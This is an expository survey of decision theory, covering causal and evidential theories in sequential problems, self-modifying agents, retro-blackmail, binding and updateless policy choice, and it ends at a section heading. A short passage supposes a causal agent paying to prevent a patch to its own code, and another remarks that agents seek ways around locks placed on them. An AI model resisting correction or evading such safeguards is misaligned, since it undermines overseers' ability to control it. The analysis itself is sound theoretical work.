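The same pattern appears in *Two Rooms*, a problem from Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory*. The second room contains an envelope with $40 and two boxes, A and B, with $100 between them. A reliable predictor has put the whole $100 in B if it predicted that the agent would take A, the whole $100 in A if it predicted B, and $50 in each if it predicted the envelope. The causal values of A and B always add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more, and a CDT agent never takes the envelope. It nearly always finds its box empty, so if it can enter the first room instead and collect $35, it does, even though it could have taken a certain $40 in the second.

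Spencer argues that a rational agent should always prefer a decision with an option it knows yields $40 to one whose only possible result is $35, since extra options can't hurt someone who will choose well. The agent's choice of the first room is reasonable given how it would behave in the second. But on Spencer's view, it is a mistake to be an agent that has to avoid the second room because it would choose badly there.

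### Ahmed's argument from sequences

Arif Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), turns the usual case for taking both of Newcomb's boxes against CDT itself. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, reconstructs the argument, which runs as follows:

1. The case for taking both boxes relies on a principle about single acts: do not choose an act if you know that some alternative you can identify would leave you better off.
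2. Whatever supports this principle also supports a principle about sequences: do not make a series of choices if you know in advance that some identifiable alternative series would leave you better off.
3. In some problems, CDT leads an agent to make such a series of choices.
4. Causalists must therefore reject the principle about sequences, which leaves them with no reason to accept the one about single acts.

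The example *Newcomb Insurance* supports the third step. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After choosing, but before looking inside, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was accurate. A bet on accuracy wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet against it wins $75 or loses $25.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
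|---|---|---|
| **One box, bet on accuracy** | $125 | −$75 |
| **One box, bet against** | $75 | $75 |
| **Both boxes, bet on accuracy** | $25 | $25 |
| **Both boxes, bet against** | $175 | −$25 |

Once the agent has taken its boxes, it should bet that the prediction was accurate if it thinks the predictor is more than 75% reliable. It foresees this bet when it chooses the boxes. If m is its probability that the predictor expected one box, taking one box is worth 200m − 75 dollars and taking both is worth 25 dollars. A CDT agent therefore takes one box if m is above ½ and both if m is below ½. In either case, making the opposite choice at both stages would pay $50 more, whatever the prediction was.

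This violates the principle about sequences, but it does not necessarily make the agent poor. An agent that takes one box and bets on accuracy usually gets $125, and an EDT agent would do the same. Spencer describes a variant with a guaranteed loss. The bets are the same, but the transparent box holds $10, and the opaque box holds $50 if the predictor expected the agent to take one box and a debt of $50 if it expected the agent to take both. Suppose the first stage thinks the two predictions are equally likely, and both stages think the predictor is 90% reliable.

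| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both | First stage's estimate | Second stage's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One box, bet on accuracy** | $75 | −$125 | −$25 | $55 |
| **One box, bet against** | $25 | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| **Both boxes, bet on accuracy** | −$15 | −$15 | −$15 | −$15 |
| **Both boxes, bet against** | $135 | −$65 | $35 | −$45 |

The first stage estimates that it gains $10 by taking both boxes, whichever bet follows. The second stage gains $30 by betting on accuracy, whichever boxes the first stage took. Together they are certain to lose $15, when they could have been certain to gain $25. This is a prisoner's dilemma between two stages that want the same money and disagree only about probabilities. They disagree because the second stage treats the choice of boxes as evidence of the prediction, while the first stage, which makes that choice, does not.

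Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, blames the loss on this difference in perspective. An observer can see that the agent's choice is evidence about what was predicted, and Ahmed sees no reason for the agent to disregard that evidence while choosing. Spencer, who also rejects CDT, thinks that both choices in this example are rational and that a sure loss over a sequence does not by itself prove that any choice in it was a mistake.

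Schwarz rejects the step from single acts to sequences. The principle about single acts is attractive because an agent should make the most of the situation it is in, and at each stage it controls only its present act. A matching principle for groups would be absurd, since neither player in a prisoner's dilemma, for instance, can bring about mutual cooperation alone. This is a good answer to Ahmed's second step, but it commits Schwarz to saying that the right bet depends on timing. If the agent chose its boxes and its bet at the same time, it would control both, and every plan that included a bet on accuracy would pay less than some other plan.

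### Deliberating until beliefs settle

Many causalists say that an agent should not act on its first calculation, because leaning towards an act already tells it something about the prediction. Solomon describes an alternative in which the agent calculates expected utilities, becomes more confident that it will perform the best act, revises its beliefs about the world accordingly, and repeats the process until nothing changes. At that point, called a *deliberational equilibrium*, every act that the agent still thinks it might perform has the same expected utility.

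In the Adversarial Offer, a buyer who leans towards B1 comes to think that the seller foresaw this and left B1 empty, so B2 looks better. As he leans towards B2, B1 looks better again. He settles when he thinks he is equally likely to buy either box. Schwarz argues in *More troublesome sequential choices* that this protects the buyer. Schwarz requires a choice to look best by the beliefs the agent has when choosing. Neither purchase does, and neither does declining, since a buyer who is sure he will decline expects to find money in both boxes. The buyer should therefore stay undecided. If the seller can foresee his indecision but not how it will end, the buyer pays $1 and gets $3 half the time, for an average gain of $0.50. He has no reason to pay on Monday, and he does better than the EDT buyer, who gains nothing.

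If the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, an undecided buyer loses $0.25 on average, even though each box still looks worth at least $0.50. Schwarz concludes that the problem then has no equilibrium. He thinks declining is intuitively better than buying, but could understand someone who said rationality gives no advice here. This case matters most for a program, because its tie-breaking rule is part of its code, and a seller who has read the code knows the rule. The defence therefore requires a source of randomness that the seller can't read or copy.

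Solomon shows that deliberation alone doesn't help in the room with the envelope, because the agent's probability of taking the $40 falls to zero, and proposes adding an aversion to risk. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which Solomon uses, an agent starts from an act's worst outcome and gives reduced weight to the chance of doing better, for example by replacing a probability p with p². With p², an agent that thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor expected the envelope and a 25% chance for each box values each box at $31.25 and takes the $40. It would then also choose this room over the one with $35.

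The same rule does not lead to a stable decision in the Adversarial Offer. A buyer who squares probabilities values buying a box that has a chance p of containing money at 3p² − 1 dollars. This is −$0.25 when p is 50%, so he leans towards declining. But the surer he is that he will decline, the surer he is that the seller expected it and filled both boxes. Once p reaches 75%, he values buying a box at about $0.69 and wants to buy again.

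Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a different repair, in which the buyer considers several probability distributions instead of one and judges each act by the distribution under which it does worst. Each box is probably empty under one of these distributions, so he buys neither and has no reason to pay on Monday. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the extra $1,000 is there under every distribution. This avoids the loss and keeps the causalist's main argument, but he no longer has a single probability for each possibility.

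### A tragedy of the commons within one agent

Other causalists accept that their theory leads to losses but deny that this counts against it. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow gives the example *Utility Cycle*, in which an agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C. A predictor has already guessed which box the agent will take. It is right 80% of the time, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to have picked either of the other two boxes. It has left the predicted box empty, put $100 in the next box in the cycle A, B, C, A, and put a bill for $100 in the remaining one.

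Suppose the agent asks an assistant to fetch A, and the assistant offers to fetch B instead for $60. C is no longer available, and the prediction concerns the box the agent ends up with. If the agent keeps A, the predictor probably left A empty and put $100 in B. If the agent swaps to B, the predictor probably left B empty and put the bill in A. Allowing for the predictor's errors, B looks $70 better than A in both cases, so a causalist pays the $60 to swap. The same reasoning applies whichever box the agent first asks for. The boxes are worth nothing on average, so the agent loses an average of $60 each time, although it could have avoided this by asking for B at the start and refusing to swap.

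Gallow thinks the agent is right to swap. He compares its stages to separate people who can't coordinate, and calls the result an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons", after cases in which people each act reasonably but together ruin a shared resource. He concedes that the usual defence for Newcomb's problem does not work here, because an agent that was indifferent between A and B would keep its $60 in the same environment.

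Schwarz disagrees on both points. He argues that no tragedy of the commons can arise among people who care only about the total good, and the stages here care only about the agent's total winnings. He also thinks the setup does favour EDT agents. Box A is empty if the predictor expects the agent to ask for A and keep it, but contains the bill if the predictor expects a swap. The agent that swaps was therefore holding a worse box before the assistant made the offer.

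Schwarz's first point needs a qualification, because people with a single goal can undercut each other if they have different beliefs, as the two stages do in Spencer's variant of Newcomb Insurance. But in Utility Cycle the stages don't have to disagree. If the agent holds fixed what the predictor expected about swapping, swapping looks better even before the agent has asked for a box. Gallow's comparison therefore fits Spencer's example better than his own.

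### Whether the fault lies with a stage or with the design

Critics of CDT may mean that the agent chooses irrationally at some stage, or that nobody should build an agent that chooses this way. The reply that no stage controls the whole sequence addresses the first charge, but only in some cases. It works for Monday, when the buyer picks the smaller of the two losses open to him, but not for Tuesday, when he controls everything that remains and could keep his dollar. The Adversarial Offer without the opt-out has only one stage, so the loss can't come from stages failing to coordinate.

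The charge of irrationality therefore rests mainly on the single offer. The charge is strong against a buyer who acts on his first calculation, since he knows that he will regret the purchase before he opens the box. He can reply that he is maximising what he can cause, but Oesterheld and Conitzer note that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are themselves Dutch books. It would be odd to accept those arguments and dismiss this one. The charge is weaker against causalists who deliberate to equilibrium or judge acts by the worst distribution, because their theories do not imply that the buyer should buy a box.

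A designer can't appeal to a lack of control, because she writes the code for every stage. If she finishes before the seller makes a prediction, she is in the position of the early stage in Newcomb's problem, so even by CDT she should choose a program that declines over one that predictably buys. The risk is also more practical than in Newcomb's problem, because the seller profits and so has a reason to look for programs that follow CDT, whereas Newcomb's predictor gives money away.

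It does not follow that the designer should use EDT. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game in which EDT earns less than some forms of CDT. The agent sees a fair coin land and says "Up" or "Down". A demon hears this and tries to guess how the coin landed. It has already forecast, almost perfectly, what the agent would say after each result, and it guesses at random if the agent's word tells it nothing or surprises it. The agent's payoffs are:

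| Coin | Agent says | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | Up | 40 | 400 |
| **Heads** | Down | 0 | 0 |
| **Tails** | Up | 40 | 28 |
| **Tails** | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every agent says "Up". After tails, an EDT agent expects 44 from "Down", because the demon will have foreseen it and will guess tails. It expects only 34 from "Up", because the demon will have foreseen that and will guess at random. So it says "Down", which reveals to the demon how the coin landed, and averages 42 over both results. Gallow's version of CDT gives equal weight to the two forecasts the demon might have made. An agent that follows it also says "Up" after tails, so the demon learns nothing and the agent averages 127.

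If the payoff of 400 were below 60, the EDT agent would earn more, although both agents would behave as before. Weatherson concludes that average earnings show which theory an agent would have done best to adopt, not which choice is rational once the coin has landed. A designer does want to know which theory to adopt, but the answer depends on the problems the agent will face, and there may be no rule that is consistent across stages in all of them. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates has a similar inconsistency, given the assumptions about belief behind these charges against CDT and EDT.

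## Self-modification as commitment

A designer who can't settle on a decision rule might hope to leave the question to the agent. A CDT agent that can edit its own code, and foresees that CDT will cost it money, has a causal reason to replace CDT with something better. Soares and Fallenstein explain why this doesn't fully work, using an example with four times:

1. The agent has a chance to modify itself.
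2. Someone copies the agent.
3. Each copy has a chance to modify itself.
4. The copies play the prisoner's dilemma against each other, where mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0.

If the agent leaves itself alone at time 1, both copies will use CDT and defect, and each will get 1. If it installs a rule that cooperates, the copying reproduces that rule, and each copy gets 2. The edit causes both copies to cooperate, so a CDT agent makes it. A rule that randomises would do no better. If each copy cooperates with probability q, each expects

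2q² + 3q(1 − q) + (1 − q)² = 1 + q

which is highest when q = 1.

Now suppose the agent missed its chance at time 1. At time 3, each copy chooses between keeping CDT, which will lead it to defect, and installing cooperation. The payoffs, with the row copy's first, are:

| | Other copy keeps CDT | Other copy installs cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep CDT** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Install cooperation** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

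An edit to one copy no longer changes the other, so each copy gains 1 by keeping CDT whatever the other does. In the only equilibrium, neither copy edits itself, which is Pareto-inefficient because both would prefer (2, 2). The copies face the same prisoner's dilemma as before, but now they choose edits instead of acts.

The agent has the same preferences and available edits at both times, and only the moment of choice differs. At each time, CDT holds fixed whatever the agent can't affect from then on, and by time 3 this includes the other copy's code. Soares and Fallenstein describe this as a shift in the agent's *optimization target*, which consists of its preferences and its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently.

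They agree that an outsider who could reprogram just one copy after time 2, for that copy's benefit, should make it defect. But they argue that a copy deciding whether to edit itself is in a different position, because identical copies will either both edit themselves or both decline.

### What a CDT agent turns itself into

Suppose that at time t an agent can install any policy π to govern everything it does afterwards. CDT tells it to choose the π with the highest value of

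E[U | do(install π at t)]

This calculation counts every effect of the new policy, including those on later copies and on predictors who examine the new code. It holds fixed any prediction based on information from before t, even one made after t. The agent therefore installs a rule that accounts for dependences that arise after the edit and ignores earlier ones.

The usual name for this rule is "Son of CDT". Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, applies it to Newcomb's problem. The agent takes one box if the predictor examined the new program, but takes both if the predictor examined the original CDT agent and worked out what program it would write. Any agents it creates later keep the same dividing moment. If a CDT agent puts off the edit, its dividing moment keeps moving forward, and it loses the chance to influence any predictions made from its code in the meantime.

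An earlier analysis, in Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), was more optimistic. Yudkowsky considered problems where the outcome depends only on what an agent chooses or would choose, not on how it reaches the choice. He imagined an agent, Gloria, who works out what agents making each choice receive and then makes the choice that pays most. A CDT agent that can make irrevocable resolutions would resolve to act as Gloria would in all such problems, and so "transforms herself wholly into Gloria".

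But this argument assumes the agent resolves before the predictor acts. If a prediction relies on information that predates the resolution, the resolution can't affect it, so the agent has no causal reason to extend the resolution to that case. Meacham gives the example of a predictor who fills Newcomb's boxes before the agent is born. In this case, even an agent that can bind itself from its first moment will take both boxes and get $1,000.

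Son of CDT also has no fixed form, because the best program to install depends on the situations the agent expects to face. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that will kill an agent's daughter unless the agent chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. An agent that could edit itself would install an alphabetical rule for that one occasion.

EDT agents also have reasons to edit themselves. In Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Soda*, experimenters randomly give each volunteer one of two sodas to drink. One soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and those who drank it later receive $1,000,000. The other creates a desire for vanilla and brings no reward. Anyone who eats vanilla gets an extra $1,000. Of the people who eat each flavour, 90% drank the matching soda.

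| EDT's estimate | Eat chocolate | Eat vanilla |
|---|---|---|
| **After drinking the soda** | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| **When committing before drinking** | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Once the agent has drunk its soda, choosing chocolate is evidence that it had the lucrative one. Because the sodas are assigned at random, a commitment made before drinking is not evidence about which one the agent will get, so an EDT agent would install a rule to eat vanilla. A CDT agent would eat vanilla without modifying itself.

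### Retro-blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein show how someone could exploit the dividing moment. In their example, a program has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher who can perfectly predict an agent from its source code has built a virus that would cost the program and himself $150 million each. If he deploys it, the program has a day to stop it by paying him $100 million. He is very risk-averse, so he will deploy it only if he is confident that the program will pay.

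Once the virus is in place, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. If the agent can edit itself before the researcher gets its code, it can avoid this loss by installing a rule against paying. The researcher reads the rule and doesn't deploy the virus.

In *retro-blackmail*, the researcher has the agent's original code, and the agent has a chance to edit itself before he decides what to do. He uses the original code to predict whether the agent will make the edit and whether it will then pay. The agent's results, in millions of dollars, are:

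| | Researcher expects payment and deploys | Researcher expects refusal and holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent stays willing to pay** | −100 | 0 |
| **Agent installs a rule to refuse** | −150 | 0 |

An edit that makes the agent refuse to pay doesn't change its original code, so a CDT agent regards the researcher's prediction as fixed. On that view, the edit can only cost the agent money. The agent therefore stays willing to pay, the researcher foresees this, and the agent loses $100 million. If the original code had led the agent to make the edit, the researcher would have foreseen that too and left the agent alone.

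Making the edit earlier doesn't help, because the code that the researcher will read already exists when the agent starts running.

The agent may even pay to avoid the edit. Suppose someone is about to patch the agent so that it refuses to pay the researcher, and let r be the probability the agent assigns to the researcher predicting that it will avoid this patch and pay. The agent then calculates that the patch would cost it r × $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein note that r can consistently be 1, in which case the agent would pay $49 million to prevent the patch. It would then pay the researcher as well, losing $149 million in total, whereas an agent whose original code led it to accept the patch would lose nothing.

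### How much an early edit would achieve

A defender of CDT can reply that the agent would edit itself as soon as it could, and would then do well in almost every problem it met. Suppose it faces many Newcomb problems with perfect predictors, 5% of whom rely on information from before the edit. Son of CDT would average

0.95 × $1,000,000 + 0.05 × $1,000 = $950,050

An agent that always took one box would average $1,000,000, and a CDT agent that never edited itself would average $1,000. On these figures, the edit captures about 95% of the available gain.

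The reply is convincing if nobody controls how often old information matters, but a blackmailer does. Anyone who keeps the original code can use it to set up a new problem years later, so the danger doesn't necessarily fade. The blackmailer also doesn't need to be a perfect predictor. If he is risk-neutral and stands to gain $100 million if the agent pays and lose $150 million if it refuses, the threat is profitable in expectation whenever he is more than 60% sure of payment.

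The reply also assumes that the agent can edit itself early. But a program might learn to rewrite itself only after its developers have studied it and made many copies. Those copies would be in the same position as the copies at time 3.

The losses may also be smaller. Old code may be a poor guide to what an agent will do after years of learning, and the blackmail example assumes that the researcher can predict this. A CDT agent might also refuse to pay to deter later threats. Refusing costs it an extra $50 million now, which is worthwhile if it prevents a later $100 million demand that was otherwise more than 50% likely. As Yudkowsky points out, a CDT agent can likewise take one box to influence a predictor's later forecasts, but only if the predictor learns from the agent's record. If everyone knows which problem is the last, the agent has no reason to protect its reputation there, and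 therefore none in the problem before it, and so on back to the first.

The reply does less to justify building a CDT agent in the first place. A designer who acts before any prediction is made should write the refusal into the original code, even by CDT's standards. But she may lack a general rule for such cases, and Soares and Fallenstein admitted in 2015 that nobody had fully formalised one. Letting a CDT agent improve itself may therefore be a reasonable fallback, though the designer could do better if she knew what rule to write.

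### Edits that a later stage can undo

The edit at time 1 helps only if it lasts, and in the four-time example the copies can reverse it. Suppose the agent changes its rule for playing the prisoner's dilemma but still uses CDT to decide on later edits. At time 3, if the other copy stays cooperative, each copy expects a payoff of 3 from editing itself back to defection and 2 from leaving itself alone. Both therefore change back, and each gets 1. The stage at time 1 can foresee this, so it gains nothing from the edit.

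An edit commits an agent only if its later versions keep it. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who forecasts the agent's final choice will ignore an edit that the agent is going to reverse. A less careful predictor might read only the current code and fill the box, and the agent could then undo the edit, take both boxes, and collect $1,001,000. Other parties therefore have reason to check whether an edit is permanent before they rely on it.

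An agent can make an edit last by removing its own power to edit, but this also prevents it from correcting mistakes or making improvements. Meacham describes a partial form of binding, which fixes the agent's choices in some situations and leaves the others open. For example, the agent could lock its rule for Newcomb's problem and keep the ability to improve its search routines. To do this, it must foresee which situations need a fixed choice. It must also close off indirect routes, because a version that can't rewrite itself may still be able to write a new program and hand control to it.

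Another way is to attach a penalty to breaking the commitment. The penalty must exceed what a later stage would gain by doing so, which is $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and $50 million once the virus is in place. If the penalty works, nobody has to pay it, but setting it up may be costly. Yudkowsky discusses an example from the philosopher Edward McClennen, in which the column player moves second:

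| | Column holds back | Column takes advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Row trusts** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row plays safe** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever Row does, Column gets 1 more by taking advantage than by holding back, so Row plays safe and both get 2. If Column attaches a penalty of more than 1 to taking advantage, Row can trust Column, and Column gets 3. McClennen supposes that making the commitment lowers Column's payoff, perhaps to 2.8. Row also has to be able to see the commitment. If Column secretly commits to holding back whatever Row does, Row still plays safe and Column gets 1, its worst result.

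A penalty lets a later stage break the commitment for a good enough reason, which is useful when circumstances change, but an opponent can exploit it. Suppose the agent would lose an extra $60 million if it paid the blackmailer. It would refuse to pay $100 million to prevent $150 million of damage but would pay to prevent $200 million. Someone else also has to enforce the penalty, because a stage that can edit its own code could delete a penalty that exists only in that code.

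The remaining option is to install a rule that later stages won't want to change. McClennen preferred resolute agents, who stick to their plans without spending resources on a commitment device. Yudkowsky thinks a better rule would make the same choice in the moment as it would have made in advance, so that the agent needs no resolve. Son of CDT is such a rule for the copies at time 3. Each copy still judges edits by what they would have caused if the agent had made them at time 1, when a change to one copy would have changed both. By that standard, editing itself back to defection would give a payoff of 1 instead of 2, so the copy doesn't make the edit.

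But an agent with a bad rule can also judge that it should keep that rule. Yudkowsky mentions an agent that values its way of thinking more than any possible payoff, and so never changes it. Son of CDT has a related problem. Each later stage will judge, as the first did, that fixing its vulnerability to retro-blackmail is useless, so the agent stays vulnerable permanently even if nothing prevents it from changing.

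A stage that malfunctions or makes a mistake could also overwrite a self-endorsing rule, whereas a lock might prevent this. A lock or a deposit may be easier for others to check than a complicated decision rule. But an agent that wants to escape a lock or a penalty will look for ways around it, and a more capable agent will find more of them. So for an agent with broad powers to edit itself, the rule that decides about edits matters most, and locks and penalties are better as safeguards.

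### Whether the power to bind oneself excuses a theory

The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that if agents lose money because they can't commit themselves, their decision theory may not be to blame. Meacham states their view as the *Binding Principle*, according to which a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

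In the *Satan's Apple* problem, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. The first is half the apple, and each later piece is half the size of the one before. He offers them all to Eve, one by one, within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many pieces. Accepting or refusing any one piece can't change whether she accepts infinitely many, so she accepts each one. She ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, although she could have had 0 by refusing them all. If she could bind herself to stop after 100 pieces, she would get almost 1.

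A second example shows how the principle can protect CDT. A man in the desert is an hour's walk from both Damascus and Aleppo. Night falls in five hours, and jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert then. Death is waiting in whichever city he was reliably predicted to visit. As he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so under CDT he should turn around. He wanders for four hours before he has to head for the nearer city. If he could bind himself, he would choose a city at once and spend those hours resting.

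The principle helps EDT as well. Suppose an agent bets on ten baseball games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in each. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the agent will win it. Given either announcement, EDT favours the Red Sox, because that bet wins more and loses less. Over the ten games, an EDT agent can expect to lose $7, while a CDT agent bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7. An EDT agent that could bind itself before the announcements would also bet on the Yankees, so under the principle its loss doesn't count against EDT. CDT's loss still counts against it when a predictor fills the boxes before the agent is born, because binding doesn't help there.

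Meacham rejects the principle because adding the option to bind oneself creates a different decision problem. If a theory gives bad advice to agents who lack that option, the good advice it would give to agents who have it is no defence. He compares this with the claim that the man in the desert needs only a coin whose result Death can't foresee. The coin would give the man a 50% chance of survival, but it would also change his situation. Omniscience would help him too, and nobody thinks this excuses a theory that gives bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

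Meacham accepts a weaker principle, that a theory is not at fault for a bad result that no theory could avoid unless the agent could bind itself. But some theories avoid these results without binding. For example, an agent could follow a rule of doing whatever it would have bound itself to do, judged by its initial beliefs and values. This rule is close to the "updateless" rules that choose a whole policy in advance. An agent can follow it even if it can't bind itself, so the weaker principle doesn't excuse CDT or EDT.

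Arntzenius and his colleagues treat binding as an extra act that settles the agent's later choices. Binding could instead be understood as the willpower to carry out any plan, but Meacham argues that this wouldn't help an agent that always follows CDT, because the agent would have to stop following CDT to carry out a plan that CDT rejects. Self-modification avoids this problem because the stage that makes the edit follows CDT, but later stages need not.

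Meacham's objection is strong as a point about how to judge theories. A designer might still set it aside if she could give every agent she built the power to bind itself. But the four-time example undermines this defence too, because the copies at time 3 have full power to bind themselves and, under CDT, they should not use it.

### When power over later choices does harm

In the cases so far, the power to commit has at worst gone unused, but Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* gives a case where having power over a later choice leaves a CDT agent worse off. It builds on Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance, in which the agent chooses its boxes and then bets on whether the predictor foresaw how many it would take. As before, the opaque box holds $100 only if the predictor expected the agent to take that box alone. In Schwarz's version, the agent can also let a fair coin decide how many boxes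 it takes. The predictor always foresees the agent's choice, including a choice to toss the coin, but can't foresee how the coin will land.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| **One box, bet on accuracy** | $125 | −$75 |
| **One box, bet against** | $75 | $75 |
| **Both boxes, bet on accuracy** | $25 | $25 |
| **Both boxes, bet against** | $175 | −$25 |
| **Coin, bet on accuracy** | $75 | −$25 |
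| **Coin, bet against** | $125 | $25 |

The figures for the coin are averages over its two results.

Schwarz's version of CDT allows a choice only if it still looks best once the agent expects to make it. Where several choices pass this test, the agent must take the one with the highest expected payoff. Suppose first that the agent chooses its boxes and its bet together. If it intends to take one box and bet on accuracy, it is sure that the predictor expected one box. Taking both boxes and betting against accuracy then looks better, at $175 instead of $125. The only plan that passes the test is to toss the coin and bet against accuracy. The predictor is equally likely to have expected one box or both, so this plan is worth

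½ × $125 + ½ × $25 = $75

Now suppose that the agent chooses one step at a time. After deliberately taking one box or both, it will be sure that the predictor foresaw its choice and will bet on accuracy, so it can no longer combine taking both boxes with a bet against accuracy. If it intends to take one box, it expects $125 from taking one, $25 from taking both, and $125 from tossing the coin and then betting against accuracy. Taking one box therefore passes the test. Taking both boxes and tossing the coin each pass too, but they are worth only $25 and $75, so the agent takes one box and gets $125.

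An agent that can fix both choices at once therefore ends up $50 worse off on average than one that chooses step by step. Whatever the box contains, the coin plan does at least as well as taking one box and betting on accuracy. If the box is full, both plans yield $125. If it is empty, the coin plan yields $25, while the other loses $75. But the agent that chooses step by step always finds the box full, while the agent that fixes both choices finds it full only half the time. Schwarz concludes that an agent with the power to bind its later choice should not use it.

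This advice may be hard for a CDT agent to follow. If the agent intends to take one box without binding itself, it is sure that the box is full. It therefore values binding itself to take both boxes and bet against accuracy at $175. Just having that option can make the better outcome unstable. To avoid this, the agent would have to give up, in advance, the power to bind itself.

The result depends on the version of CDT. Schwarz also considers a permissive version, which allows any choice that passes the test, even if another would yield more. An agent following this version can carry out the coin plan step by step, so having both choices at once need not make a difference. For the stricter version, he proves under some further assumptions that if an agent would not carry out its best plan step by step, then controlling the whole plan is a sign that it faces worse options.

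The example also depends on when the agent gains the power to install a permanent policy. If it could do so before the predictor made a forecast, the policy would cause the forecast, and taking one box and betting on accuracy would be worth $125, more than any other plan in the table. After the forecast, the same power is harmful, because CDT treats the contents of the box as fixed and the agent is tempted by a plan that the predictor would have foreseen.

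## Choosing a policy instead of an act

An agent that missed its chance to install the best policy before anyone forecast its behaviour could still act as if it had done so. Each stage would work out which policy was best from one fixed standpoint, usually the agent's position before it had observed anything, and then take the action that policy prescribes for its own situation. This would end the game between the stages, because no stage would be choosing a reply to the others.

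*UDT1.01*, the first post in a series about theories of this kind, uses the example of *Parfit's hitchhiker*. An agent needs a lift out of the desert, and a driver who predicts people very reliably will give it one only if she expects it to pay her $10,000 in town. Once in town, the agent gains nothing by paying, so a CDT or EDT agent would keep its money. The driver foresees this and leaves it to die. A policy of paying costs $10,000 but saves the agent's life, so an agent that follows the best policy pays, even though nobody can force it to.

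Comparing policies is not enough, because the comparison also has to ignore what the agent has learned since. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. Once the agent sees the million, any policy of taking both boxes looks $1,000 better than one of leaving the $1,000 behind. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, therefore separate theories that use the agent's observation o from theories that do not. For a causal reasoner, the two calculations are:

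Updateful: E[U | do(a), o]

Updateless: E[U | do(π)]

where a is an act and π is a whole policy. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, an agent that always takes both boxes averages

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

while one that leaves the $1,000 behind only when it sees the million averages

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

An updateless agent still uses its observations, but only to find out which of the policy's instructions applies to it.

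The forecast in such a problem has to depend on the policy too. If the predictor tried to forecast the act and then showed the agent the result, an agent could take one box exactly when the million was missing, and every forecast would be wrong.

### The standpoint and the dependences

Proposals of this kind differ in the point from which a policy is judged and in what is taken to depend on it. McClennen's *resolute choice* is the most modest. A resolute agent makes a plan and later carries it out, even if another act has come to look better. The agent judges plans from the moment of planning and may compare them by any rule.

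A hitchhiker who plans in the desert and is resolute will pay in town. But resoluteness is no help to an agent that had no chance to plan. In *counterfactual mugging*, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. After tails it asks the agent for $10. After heads it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. A policy of paying is worth

½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45

If a resolute agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, it can refuse to pay because it has no earlier plan to keep. An updateless agent still pays, because it follows the policy that would have been best before the toss.

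Causal policy selection takes this earlier standpoint but counts only what the policy causes. Barnett defends a version of it in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*. He thinks CDT is right that only causal effects matter, but wrong to treat predictions and simulations as irrelevant to the choice, since they respond to the agent's policy. Such an agent takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem. Unlike Son of CDT, it also resists retro-blackmail, because the researcher's forecast depends on the policy in the original code.

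However, causal policy selection still defects against an identical twin in the prisoner's dilemma. Changing one program's policy doesn't cause the other program to change, and evaluating the policy from an earlier point in time doesn't alter that. Cooperation requires a different notion of dependence, in which two copies of a program can't have different policies because they compute the same function. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* compares this to someone predicting that a calculator will show 76 when given 34 + 42. The prediction and the display agree because both depend on addition.

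Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, and functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed later, both count such logical dependences. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The sum runs over possible courses of events E, and M(f, E) is the probability that the agent's "mathematical intuition", as Dai calls it, gives to E if the agent's program implements f. In FDT, the agent instead considers what would happen if the function it computes had a different output. MacDermott and colleagues think the two theories are meant to capture the same kind of dependence, although neither has a full formal definition.

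| Proposal | Standpoint | Dependences that count | Against an identical twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Resolute choice** | When the agent plans | Left to its rule for comparing plans | Depends on that rule |
| **Causal policy selection** | Before any observation | What the policy causes | Defects |
| **UDT** | Before any observation | What follows logically from the program's policy | Cooperates |
| **FDT** | Before any observation | What follows logically from the function's output | Cooperates |

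### When each copy chooses for itself

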